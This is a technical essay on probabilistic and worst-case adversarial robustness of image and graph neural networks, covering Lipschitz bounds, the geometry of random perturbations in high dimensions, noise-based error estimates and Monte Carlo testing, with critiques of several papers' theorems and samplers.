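*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* uses a similar volume argument to estimate how close the lowest value in a random sample comes to the true minimum. Its formula assumes that the ball around the minimum lies wholly inside a region of volume 1, so it lacks the correction for points near the edge. According to the paper, the bound can become too loose to be useful in high dimensions or when Λ is large. The paper also gives a tighter estimate from extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the gaps between the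 most extreme sampled values and requires the sampled values to follow a particular limiting distribution. With the spikes, 100 draws will usually all return 0, and the gaps between them provide no information about a peak at 1.

We can also use Λ to bound output changes at untested points. If every point in the neighbourhood is within a distance s of a tested point, no output change can exceed the largest tested one by more than Λs. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) applies this idea to simulators written as computer code. By the paper's formula, if we split a region into K cells of equal volume and draw M random points, the probability of leaving some cell empty is at most K(1 − 1/K)^M. Dividing each side of a three-dimensional box into ten parts gives 1,000 cells, and about 9,900 draws reduce this probability to 5%. In ten dimensions, reaching 5% takes about 260 billion draws. The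 paper's guarantee also does not apply where the true system jumps, for example when a moving object hits a wall that the simulator lacks.

The neighbourhood can be covered with fewer small balls when the function is smoother. A proof in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) approximates the function in each ball by a linear one. The error then shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the error multiplies the number of balls by about 2^(d/2) instead of 2^d. The growth is still exponential in d, and the proof assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate. ReLU networks don't satisfy this assumption, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

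If Λε ≤ σ, no sampling is necessary. Every output change is at most Λε, so no failure is possible, in any number of dimensions. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) compares this approach with the verifier CROWN for classifiers that return a set of likely labels. Networks built to have a small Λ gave less pessimistic bounds on how often the set still contains the right label under attack. On the larger tasks, bounds were feasible only for networks with Λ = 1.

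### An average over the most harmful distribution

The other way to close the gap is to compute the average-case failure rate under the most harmful distribution on each input's neighbourhood. If every distribution is allowed, this one can put all its probability on a failure x* whenever the neighbourhood contains one. Its failure rate is then 1 if there is a failure and 0 otherwise, so the average over inputs is W.

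This needs no assumption about the network, but we must be free to choose the distribution. Distributions with a density cannot put all their probability on a single point, but they can concentrate on any region of failures with positive volume. If we allow only these distributions, the highest average is therefore T(0), the share of inputs with a local failure rate above zero. For continuous outputs, T(0) equals W, by the argument about a failure rate of exactly zero.

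The distribution must also be allowed to differ between inputs. If one input fails only when shifted left and another only when shifted right, separate distributions can give a failure rate of 100% on both, while a single shared distribution gives at most 50% on average.

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called non-parametric probabilistic robustness. It is the lowest probability of a correct label over a set of allowed distributions. To estimate it, they train a small network that takes an image and its label and outputs a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Each sample from the mixture has 128 or 256 numbers. A further step enlarges the sample to the size of the image and keeps it within the perturbation budget. The small network is trained to lower the classifier's score for the correct label relative to its highest score for a wrong label.

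They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a standard image network called ResNet18 and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Among images that the network originally classified correctly, uniform noise caused errors on 2.79% of draws and the learned distribution on 23.71%. AutoAttack, a standard collection of optimised attacks, caused errors on all of these images. The learned distribution is thus much more harmful than uniform noise, but it closes only about a fifth of the gap in error rate between uniform noise and the worst case.

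Some of the remaining gap is due to the choice of distributions. Wang and colleagues prove that their estimate is never less favourable to the network than the ideal measure, because Gaussian mixtures are a subset of all distributions. They bound the difference by the largest total variation distance between an allowed distribution and its nearest mixture. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If distributions concentrated on a single point are allowed, that distance is 1, since a Gaussian with any spread gives a single point probability zero, and the bound permits a difference of 100 percentage points.

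Training also fails to find the most harmful mixture. The most harmful image-dependent distribution must do at least as much damage as the most harmful shared one, because an image-dependent distribution can always ignore the image. In experiments with seven mixture components, however, the shared distribution did more damage, leaving 73.25% of labels correct compared with 84.17% for the image-dependent one. Skipping the enlargement step and letting the mixture depend on the label reduced accuracy to 36.92%, but the main experiments omit this version because its training was unstable and computationally demanding. The estimate is therefore a useful warning about unfamiliar noise, but not an upper bound on worst-case vulnerability.

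### The bound for graph neural networks

Abbahaddou and colleagues state their main result, Theorem 4.1, as a bound on expected vulnerability. It concerns changes to the node features of a graph convolutional network, the type of graph neural network whose layers combine neighbours' features in the way described above. In the notation used here, the theorem gives

γ = Λε/σ

where Λ is the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, one per layer, and a term that depends on the graph. Abbahaddou's thesis repeats the theorem unchanged.

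The proof has two steps. The first follows a change in the features through the network layer by layer and shows that the output change is at most Λε for every perturbation within the budget. The second applies Markov's inequality to the output change:

P[ c > σ ] ≤ E[c]/σ ≤ Λε/σ

Suppose first that Λε/σ is below 1, so that Λε < σ. The first step showed that no perturbation can then change the output by more than σ, so A and W are both zero. For instance, with Λε = 0.15 and σ = 0.5, the theorem gives γ = 30%, although the true failure rate is 0%.

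If Λε/σ is 1 or more, the theorem's bound on the probability is at least 1 and so gives no information. At exactly 1, the first step still rules out failures, because a failure has to exceed σ. Markov's inequality therefore never improves on the Lipschitz bound. Any γ from Theorem 4.1 also bounds W, consistent with Lemma 3.2, but this holds because of the Lipschitz step.

Markov's inequality would be useful with an estimate of the average output change that is smaller than Λε. If Λε = 2 but the average change is 0.05, then with σ = 0.5 the expected vulnerability is at most 0.05/0.5 = 10%, whereas Λε/σ gives 400%. The 10% bound would apply only to the average case.

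The graph term adds up weighted walks. At each step, a walk stays at a node or moves to a neighbour, and its weight reflects how many neighbours the two nodes have. Large values occur in graphs where some nodes have many more neighbours than others. For example, the one-step weights add up to about 7 for a hub with 99 neighbours that have no other edges. If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, the weights add up to exactly 1, whether that number is 2 or 100. Density alone therefore does not increase the term, although Abbahaddou and colleagues expect it to be larger in dense graphs because a change can spread along more walks.

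The theorem specifies walks of L − 1 steps for a network with L layers. This appears to be one step short, since each layer passes information along one edge. In a one-layer network with a weight of 1, raising every feature by ε can raise the hub's output by about 7ε. But a walk of zero steps stays at the hub, so the graph term is 1. The worst-case reading of the theorem needs L steps.

The proof of Theorem 4.2, which covers changes to edges, also ends with Markov's inequality, so the same two cases apply. Theorem 4.3 covers graph isomorphism networks, which add up neighbours' features without scaling them. There, γ contains a term that does not involve ε, so γ stays above zero even when the budget is zero and nothing can change. The proof replaces the difference between the neighbours' original and perturbed features with a fixed limit on the features' size, so the bound does not shrink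 with the perturbation.

### Outputs, labels and orthonormal weights

All these bounds require outputs that vary continuously. A label has no Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small step across a decision boundary can change it. Abbahaddou and colleagues say they focus on real-valued outputs, but for node predictions they also describe σ as the minimum number of nodes an attacker has to affect. A count of changed labels also jumps, so Theorem 4.1 does not bound the probability that the count exceeds σ.

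A bound on how much the scores can change also guarantees that the label stays the same if the highest score leads by enough. Suppose the highest score exceeds the second highest by g and each score can change by at most Λε. The lead can then shrink by at most 2Λε, so the label cannot change if 2Λε < g. With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.2, a lead of 0.5 is enough.

A low Λ means little unless we also know this lead. Dividing all the final scores by ten divides both Λ and the leads by ten, and γ too if σ stays fixed, but it doesn't change the label of any input.

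Abbahaddou and colleagues lower Λ differently in their own model, the Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network (GCORN), which they found more accurate under attack than an ordinary graph convolutional network. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, the largest of which is its spectral norm. GCORN pushes all these factors towards 1, which keeps the layer from amplifying a perturbation measured in ℓ2 or shrinking the useful signal to nothing.

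It does this by repeatedly correcting the weight matrix W. In the simplest version, with I for the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, one correction is

new W = W × ( I + ½(I − WᵀW) )

A stretch factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one correction, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm beforehand ensures that no factor starts above 1, which guarantees that the method converges. The corrections are part of the network's computation during training, so gradients pass through them and training optimizes the weights in their corrected form. The computation they require depends on the width of the layers, not the size of the graph. On Cora, training took 4.8 seconds with the simplest version, compared with 2.8 seconds for an ordinary network.

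Theorem 4.1 doesn't quite fit the model because it uses the largest row or column sum of absolute values in each weight matrix, while orthonormality fixes the spectral norm. In a 16×16 orthonormal matrix, the absolute values in a row can sum to anywhere from 1 to 4, so two such layers can contribute a factor of up to 16 to Λ.

When the whole feature table and the whole output are measured in ℓ2, Λ is at most 1 for any graph, because the scaled sum over neighbours, orthonormal weights and ReLU units never increase the table's ℓ2 norm. But a budget for the whole table is strict, because small changes to many nodes add up. Changing the features of each of Cora's 2,708 nodes by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 changes the table by 0.1 × √2,708, or about 5.2. Stopping after a few corrections also leaves the weights only approximately orthonormal, so a proof has to use the spectral norms of the trained matrices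 instead of assuming they equal 1.

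## Where the worst-case examples lie among sampled perturbations

Random sampling rarely hits the spikes in the counterexample because they are narrow. With many input dimensions, it may almost never hit even a failure region that covers half of all possible inputs and starts close to the original input, because of where random perturbations land.

### Nearly all draws land close to the surface

Draw a perturbation uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε in d dimensions. Volume is proportional to the dth power of the radius, so the probability that the perturbation has length r or less is

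P[ length ≤ r ] = (r/ε)^d

Differentiating this gives the density of the length, d × r^(d−1)/ε^d, which rises more steeply towards the surface as d grows. In a flat disc (d = 2), the outer 1% of the radius contains about 2% of the draws. For a 32-by-32 colour image (d = 3,072), the outer 0.1% of the radius contains 95% of the draws.

Uniform sampling therefore tests perturbations of almost the maximum size, but their direction matters more than their length. The squares of a perturbation's 3,072 components add up to about ε², so a typical component is about ε/√3,072, or 0.018ε. An attack can instead put all of ε into the one direction that does damage.

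### The share of draws beyond a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance t from the input, and every point beyond it is a failure. The failures in the neighbourhood then form a spherical cap, the piece that a flat cut takes off a ball. A sampled perturbation fails exactly when its component towards the boundary exceeds t.

To find the cap's share of the ball, cut the ball into slices parallel to the boundary. At height s, measured in units of ε, the slice is a ball of d − 1 dimensions with radius √(1 − s²), so its volume is proportional to (1 − s²)^((d−1)/2). Adding up the slices gives the exact local failure rate:

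q = [ ∫ from t/ε to 1 of (1 − s²)^((d−1)/2) ds ] / [ ∫ from −1 to 1 of (1 − s²)^((d−1)/2) ds ]

For small s, 1 − s² is close to e^(−s²), and the slices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. This gives the normal approximation

q ≈ 1 − Φ(√d × t/ε)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With d = 3,072 and t = 0.1ε, the approximation gives 1.5 failures in 100 million draws, and the exact rate is 1.4 in 100 million. Random sampling takes about 73 million draws on average to find one failure, although an attack can cause one with only a tenth of the perturbation budget. With t = 0.5ε, the exact rate is 1.5 × 10^−194.

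At t = 0.5ε, the approximation gives about 2 × 10^−169, which is 25 orders of magnitude too high. It leaves out a factor of roughly e^(−d(t/ε)⁴/4), so it is accurate only when t is well below ε/d^(1/4), which is about 0.13ε here. It also gives a positive failure rate when t is larger than ε, where the cap is empty.

We can also calculate the distance to the boundary from the failure rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for large d, a cap with share q begins at a distance of about ε × Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√d. For a failure rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so in 3,072 dimensions the boundary is at 2.33ε/55.4, or about 4% of the budget.

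| Dimensions d | Distance to the boundary at a 1% failure rate | Distance at a rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% of ε | 99.99% of ε |
| 784 (28-by-28 grey image) | 8.3% | 17% |
| 3,072 (32-by-32 colour image) | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| 150,528 (224-by-224 colour image) | 0.6% | 1.2% |

When 1% of sampled perturbations cause a failure, the smallest successful attack needs nearly the whole perturbation budget in two dimensions, but less than a hundredth of it for a 224-by-224 image.

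If the decision boundary is flat, the average failure rate gives a worst-case guarantee much stronger than the Lipschitz volume bound, because the failures must fill a whole cap of the ball. With such a boundary, a network that fails on less than 1% of draws from a ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions has no failures within 0.04ε of the input, a radius about 24 times smaller than the one sampled.

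### The square-root-of-dimension gap

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compare the distance to the boundary in a random direction with the shortest distance, t. Let n be the direction straight towards the boundary and v a random direction, both of length 1. Moving a distance r along v brings the input closer to the boundary by r × (v·n), so it reaches the boundary when r = t/(v·n). If v·n is negative, the input must move along −v instead. The size of v·n is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, so r is about √d × t. For a 32-by-32 colour image, d is 3,072 and r is about 55 times the shortest distance.

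They also consider an attacker who can search for the best perturbation, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The part of n inside this subspace has a length of about √(m/d), so the nearest failure in it is at a distance of about

√(d/m) × t

Suppose an attacker can perturb a d-dimensional input only within a random m-dimensional subspace. Setting m = d gives the worst case, and m = 1 gives a single random direction. With m at 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one that works without the restriction. Mostly random noise with a little optimisation is therefore much more dangerous than purely random noise. One demonstration used only perturbations that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. The network mislabelled the resulting picture, although the words were invisible in it.

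For curved boundaries, the theorem needs a limit on the curvature κ. Take the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it at a given point, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. The theorem requires

κ × t ≤ 0.2 × m/(ζ × d)

where ζ depends on m and on how often we allow the result to fail. For m = 250 in 3,072 dimensions, a result that holds with 80% probability requires a radius of curvature of at least about 80t. For a single random direction, ζ is above 1,000, and the required radius is about 17 million times t. The condition is therefore quite mild for subspaces and extremely strict for pure noise.

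Most of the experiments also concern subspaces. Fawzi and colleagues divided the measured distance by the predicted distance on four image networks and obtained average ratios between 1.00 and 1.10. Even their smallest subspaces had a hundredth of the input dimensions, which is about 1,500 for a 224-by-224 image. Franceschi (2018) studied purely random noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* and found that the √d scaling accurately predicts the robustness of deep networks.

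### From errors under noise to the nearest error

Gaussian noise makes the relation even simpler. It adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation τ, the noise level, to every pixel value. Its component towards a flat boundary is a single normal variable with the same standard deviation, so the failure rate and the distance satisfy

q = 1 − Φ(t/τ), or t = τ × Φ⁻¹(1 − q)

This is exact in any number of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the noise has standard deviation τ = 0.1 in each coordinate and the error rate is 1%, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. Typical noise has a length of 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions, where it is 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

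They tested whether trained networks follow this formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. We should therefore expect nearby adversarial examples, given the networks' ordinary errors under noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the formula, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was a clearer exception, because it resisted small attacks better but did no better under noise.

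The paper's single-image examples show how rough the formula's predictions can be. With noise at τ = 0.08, the model labeled a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. In another example, the model labeled a CIFAR-10 picture "frog" in 0.21% of draws at τ = 0.04. The formula gives a distance of 0.115 for this picture, although the paper prints 0.081, and PGD found an error at 0.159.

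A weaker result holds for failure regions of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network fails on a share q of the noisy copies of an image, with q below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within τ × Φ⁻¹(1 − q) of a failure. A flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from failure as possible. Ford and colleagues found that the networks they tested were already close to this limit.

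The inequality concerns the noisy copies, but the original image can be much farther from a failure. Suppose a network fails only on inputs farther than 5.71 from the original image, and on all of them. With τ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, it fails on 1% of noisy copies, and half of the copies lie within 0.17 of a failure, while the original image is 5.71 away from the nearest one.

Other theorems apply the same idea to the data themselves. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes one that covers any classifier in which each class fills less than half of the cube of possible images. As d grows, the mean squared change per pixel needed to push most points out of their class shrinks towards zero. Such proofs have to assume something about how the data are distributed, for instance that they are spread evenly over a sphere. *From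 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that real images may lie close to a more structured surface, and concludes that the sphere result alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

### Accurate classifiers that withstand large noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that high accuracy, resistance to large random noise and vulnerability to small attacks can occur together. For one input at distance t from a flat boundary, they bound the failure rate by

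q ≤ ½ × (1 − t²/ε²)^(d/2)

At t = 0.1ε and d = 3,072, this gives one in 10 million, about seven times the exact rate.

They then add a distribution of data in which each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the classifier separates them with a plane halfway between the centres. The centres are only 0.1 apart, but in 10,000 dimensions a point rarely lies more than a few hundredths from its own centre along the line between them. By their bounds, the classifier therefore mislabels at most 2 points in a million when the data are uniform. Nearly every point is also about 0.05 from the plane, so an attack of length 0.15 works on nearly all of them. But random perturbations from a ball of radius 0.15 cause an error at most 8 times in 100,000.

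The argument needs a gap between the typical point and the boundary. Two half-balls that meet along their flat faces lack this gap, since typical points in d dimensions lie only about 1/√d from the boundary. If the noise comes from a ball of the same radius as the data, the error rate is 25% for any d, because the noise component perpendicular to the boundary has an even chance of being larger than the point's distance from it and an even chance of pointing towards it.

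A more general theorem applies when the boundary is a warped plane with slope at most L, but it covers noise only up to roughly 1/L times the distance to the plane. Covering noise ten times as long as the shortest attack therefore requires a slope below about 0.1, which means a rather flat boundary.

Sutton and colleagues conclude from these results that searching for adversarial vulnerability with random noise takes exponentially many samples. This is true if the length of the noise stays a fixed multiple of t as d grows. The formula that Ford and colleagues use is based on the same geometry but holds τ fixed instead, so the length grows like √d and the failure rate stays the same.

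For their experiments, they trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart and attacked each image along a single gradient direction. They then took the images on which the attack had succeeded and tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times the attack's length. They also tested two existing ImageNet networks. These are the results on test images, with medians over pairs of classes for the first three rows:

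| Data | Images that the attack breaks | Of these, broken by at least one random draw at 2× | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The last three columns count every image with at least one failure among 2,000 draws, so the share of draws that fail is much lower. At ten times the attack's length, 4 of the 2,000 draws caused an error for one CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane, and 83 did for a picture of a cat.

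Even these rates are far higher than a flat boundary would produce at the distance where the attack succeeded. For the aeroplane picture, the attack had a length of 0.39, and a flat boundary at that distance would give 1.4 failures in 100 million draws. To produce 4 in 2,000, the boundary would have to lie about 0.20 from the picture. For the cat, it would have to lie at 0.61, but the attack had a length of 1.94. Two explanations fit these numbers. A search along one gradient direction finds only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so a stronger attack might have found these closer errors. The boundary could also bend towards the image farther out.

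### Isolated failures and dense regions

Sampling around a known failure distinguishes a narrow spike from a large cap more easily than sampling around the original input, where both give a low failure rate. For a failure 0.1ε beyond a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, random noise from a ball of radius ε returns the point to the correct side in only 1.4 of every 100 million draws, by symmetry. But in the spike example, a shift of 0.002 is always enough to leave a spike.

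Evidence from trained networks suggests that adversarial examples fill dense regions rather than being isolated points. Fawzi and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Tabacof and Valle that showed this. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through an image, an error found by noise and an error found by PGD, and the two errors lay in the same connected region. The success of PGD is further evidence, because the gradient around an isolated spike with flat surroundings would be zero and PGD would have no direction to follow.

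Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested the cap model directly. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found an adversarial direction with PGD and gradually turned 100 random directions towards it, keeping the perturbation's length fixed. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% within about 11% of the path from the random directions to the adversarial one. A small group of images close to the boundary also failed under random noise, and their accuracy fell more gradually. These results support the idea that failure depends mainly on the angle to the adversarial direction. They are weaker evidence for a flat boundary, because a rounded region centred on the same direction would also produce a sharp drop.

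The same paper shows how missing the cap can weaken an attack. Some defences pass an image through a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it, before classifying it. Liu and Wei found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random draw of noise, but 77.4% when they designed the attack against one fixed draw and tested it against another. The best perturbations for two different draws were almost perpendicular, with an average correlation of 0.08, so an attack designed for one draw was not much better than a random direction for the other.

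A region can have probability zero and still lie close to almost every point. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) considers a network for which the set of images belonging to a class has about 3,060 dimensions within a space of 3,072. If the set is flat, a uniform draw from the whole space lands in it with probability zero. But only 12 of the 3,072 dimensions are perpendicular to the set, so the shortest distance from an image to the set is about √(12/3,072), or 6%, of the length of a randomly oriented line from the image to a point in the set. The paper derives a related result for random images and ellipsoids, which it describes as a toy setting.

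### How flat the boundaries of trained networks are

A slight curve in the boundary can change the failure rate a great deal without changing the distance to the nearest failure. Random perturbations have length close to ε and spread over all directions, so a boundary with average curvature k moves towards or away from them by about kε²/2. A perturbation's component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only ε/√d. For d = 3,072, the boundary moves by one standard deviation when its radius of curvature 1/k is about 28ε. If the nearest failure is at t = 0.1ε, a flat boundary gives a failure rate of 1.4 in 100 million. With this curvature, the rate falls to about 3 in 100 billion if the boundary bends away from the input and rises to about 3 in a million if it bends towards the input.

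This average runs over all directions, so a few strongly curved ones have a limited effect on random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found that the decision boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks were almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few near the 1,000 images they examined. Different images shared many of the curved directions. They collected 200 of these shared directions and measured the fraction of a perturbation's length that lies within them. The fraction was 25% for random noise, which matches the expected √(200/3,072), and 60% to 64% for adversarial perturbations. Noise confined to these 200 directions caused many more errors than noise perpendicular to them.

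The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at corners, so its curvature is everywhere either zero or undefined, as *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes. The measured curvature values are averages over sampled points on the boundary, and this averaging smooths out the corners.

Deep networks do not automatically have flat decision boundaries. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that a boundary's curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) measured boundaries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found much higher curvature in standard classifiers than in robust ones. It is therefore a little surprising that the adversarially trained network of Ford and colleagues departed most from the prediction for a flat boundary. But curvature near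 an adversarial example describes the boundary close to the image, whereas typical noise lands more than 20 times farther out, where the boundary may have a different shape.

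## Estimating how often sampled perturbations fail

For a trained network, the failure rate that the formulas turn into a distance usually comes from Monte Carlo estimation, which draws perturbations at random and counts the failures.

The tester first fixes the metric, the budget ε and the output threshold σ. Choosing σ after seeing the output changes would let the tester make the failure rate as low as they like. The tester then chooses a sampling distribution, such as a uniform distribution or a model of a sensor's noise, and decides how many perturbations to draw before running the network on each one and counting the failures. If the number of draws weren't fixed in advance, the tester could start again whenever a failure turned up and eventually report a run with no failures for almost any network.

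### What 10,000 draws without a failure prove

Suppose 10,000 independent draws around one image produce no failures. If the local failure rate is q, the probability of a clean run is (1 − q)^10,000. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) = 0.0002995

With 95% confidence, the local failure rate is therefore at most about 3 in 10,000. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such runs. For runs of other lengths without failures, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of draws.

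When there are some failures, the upper bound is the rate at which so few of them would turn up only 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives these values:

| Failures in 10,000 draws | Estimated rate | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.010% | 0.047% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 0.078% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.18% |

General-purpose bounds can be much weaker. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.2% for the clean run, about 40 times the exact bound, because it does not account for how little counts of rare events vary.

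The 10,000 draws without a failure show very little about the worst case. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat decision boundary at a distance of a tenth of the perturbation budget gives a failure rate of 1.4 in 100 million, so 10,000 draws would miss it 99.99% of the time. Ruling out that boundary with 95% confidence takes about 210 million draws without a failure. If we assume that the boundary is flat, the 10,000 draws rule out failures within about 6% of the budget. Without an assumption of this kind, they put no limit on how close the nearest failure is.

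### One input or the whole data set

Now suppose the tester repeats this for 100 images and again sees no failures, for a total of a million draws. Dividing 3 by a million gives a correct bound on the average failure rate of those 100 images, but not on the rate for the data they came from. If just under 3% of all images failed on every perturbation, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them 5% of the time. The expected vulnerability A could therefore be almost 3%, and more draws around the same images would not lower this bound.

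Testing one sampled perturbation on each of a million fresh images would bound A at 3 in a million if none failed, because each pair of image and perturbation is then an independent trial that fails with probability A. But it would not show which images are vulnerable. An expected vulnerability of 4% could mean that 4% of images always fail or that every image fails 4% of the time. A good report gives both the overall rate and the failure count for each input.

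Each input's bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so among 100 inputs, as many as five bounds could be wrong on average. To have 95% confidence that all 100 are correct, we can require 99.95% confidence in each, which raises the bound after a run with no failures from 3 to 7.6 in 10,000.

In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) prefer an overall measure, tower robustness, to measures that set a tolerance for each input. They object that with a tolerance for each input, a guarantee estimated from samples involves a probability of a probability of a probability, with two extra parameters to justify. Tower robustness is named after the tower law, which states that averaging the conditional probabilities gives the overall probability. Here, averaging the local failure rates gives the expected vulnerability A.

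Some approaches use hypothesis testing and exact statistical methods, because approximations may miss adversarial examples and overstate robustness. If the inputs and perturbations are drawn independently from the distribution of interest, such a test can guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that the overall failure rate is below some limit, regardless of the network's internal structure.

### A sampler for graphs, compared with a uniform draw

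Drawing uniformly from a neighbourhood is easy to get slightly wrong, as in Algorithm 1 of Abbahaddou and colleagues. The algorithm estimates the expected vulnerability of a graph neural network. For each graph in the data, it draws a fixed number of changes to the node features, leaves the edges unchanged and counts the failures.

A change to the features is a table Z with a row for each of the n nodes and a column for each of the K features. The sampler measures the size of Z by the largest ℓp norm of any row, where the ℓp norm of a row z is (|z₁|^p + … + |z_K|^p)^(1/p). The budget therefore limits the change to each node separately.

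The sampler first draws the largest row norm r. Lemma 5.1 of the paper gives its density as

p(r) = K × r^(K−1) / ε^K, for r between 0 and ε

It then picks one node at random to receive a norm of exactly r, and draws a norm between 0 and r for every other node, using the same density with r in place of ε. Finally, it divides each node's norm s among the K features. It places K − 1 random points on the interval from 0 to 1, cutting it into pieces of lengths u₁ to u_K, and changes feature j by s × u_j^(1/p), with a random sign.

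The lemma is correct for a single node. With n nodes, the largest row norm is at most r only if all n rows have norms of at most r. In a uniform draw the rows are independent, so this has probability (r/ε)^(nK), and the density is

p(r) = nK × r^(nK−1) / ε^(nK)

The exponent should therefore be nK − 1 instead of K − 1. The proof sets n = 1 because a table with largest row norm r exists exactly when a single row with norm r exists, but this equivalence does not determine how likely each value of r is.

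The mistake has little effect on Cora, which has 1,433 features per node. The largest row norm averages 99.93% of ε under the lemma and 99.99997% under a uniform draw. The effect is much larger with ten nodes and one feature each, because the lemma then makes r uniform between 0 and ε. Half of the draws change every node by less than half the budget, compared with one in 1,024 under a uniform draw. If large changes cause the failures, the estimate will be too low. Drawing each row independently from its own ball fixes the mistake and makes r unnecessary.

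The way the sampler divides a row's norm causes a separate problem. Random cuts spread the changes evenly over the surface of the ℓ1 ball, as they should, but not over the surface of the ℓ2 ball. With two features, the sampler makes cos²θ uniform, where θ is the angle between the change and the nearer end of the first axis. This gives θ a density of sin 2θ between 0° and 90°, which is zero along the axes and highest halfway between them. Only 6% of the sampler's draws lie within 10° of an axis, compared with 22% for a uniform direction.

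With many features, the sampler makes the changes within a row too equal in size. A feature changes by more than three times its root-mean-square amount in about 0.012% of cases, compared with 0.27% for a uniform direction. If a large change to one particular feature causes the failures, the estimate can be about 22 times too low. If failures depend on the sum of many small changes, the estimate is nearly right, because the random signs make that sum approximately normal with the correct variance. Drawing K standard normal numbers and dividing them by their ℓ2 norm gives a uniform ℓ2 direction. Abbahaddou and colleagues use a different, correct procedure for ℓ∞, which gives one feature the full norm and draws the others uniformly.

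The sampled estimate and the worst-case bound should also use the same metric. With p = 1, the largest row norm is the matrix norm used in one part of Theorem 4.1, so the estimate and the theorem's bound concern the same neighbourhood. With p = 2, the largest row norm differs from the spectral norm in the paper's original distance. A typical draw that changes all 2,708 nodes of Cora has a spectral norm of about 2.4ε, so nearly every such draw lies outside the spectral-norm neighbourhood with budget ε. The sampled failure rate could therefore exceed the worst-case vulnerability for that neighbourhood.

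### What an estimate means when the sampler is different

A count of failures estimates the failure rate under the distribution that the sampler actually uses. Testing several networks with the same sampler still gives a fair comparison, but the ranking applies only to that distribution. The same limitation applies to Abbahaddou and colleagues' finding that their own model, GCORN, had the lowest estimated vulnerability of the models they compared on Cora.

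If the stated distribution makes no perturbation more than k times as likely as the sampler does, then k times the sampled rate is an upper bound on the failure rate under the stated distribution, as with an attacker's distribution. No such k exists for the ℓ2 sampler, because its density falls to zero along the axes. With two features, the estimate is 36 times too low for failures within 1° of an axis, and this factor grows without limit as the failures get closer to the axis.

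Importance sampling deliberately draws from a different distribution, one in which failures are more common. Suppose Gaussian noise with noise level τ causes a failure only when it crosses a flat boundary 5τ from the input. The failure rate is 2.9 in 10 million, and plain sampling needs about 350 million draws to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of the rate. If we centre the noise on the boundary instead, half of the draws fail. We weight each failure by its original probability density divided by its new one, and about 570 draws give the same precision.

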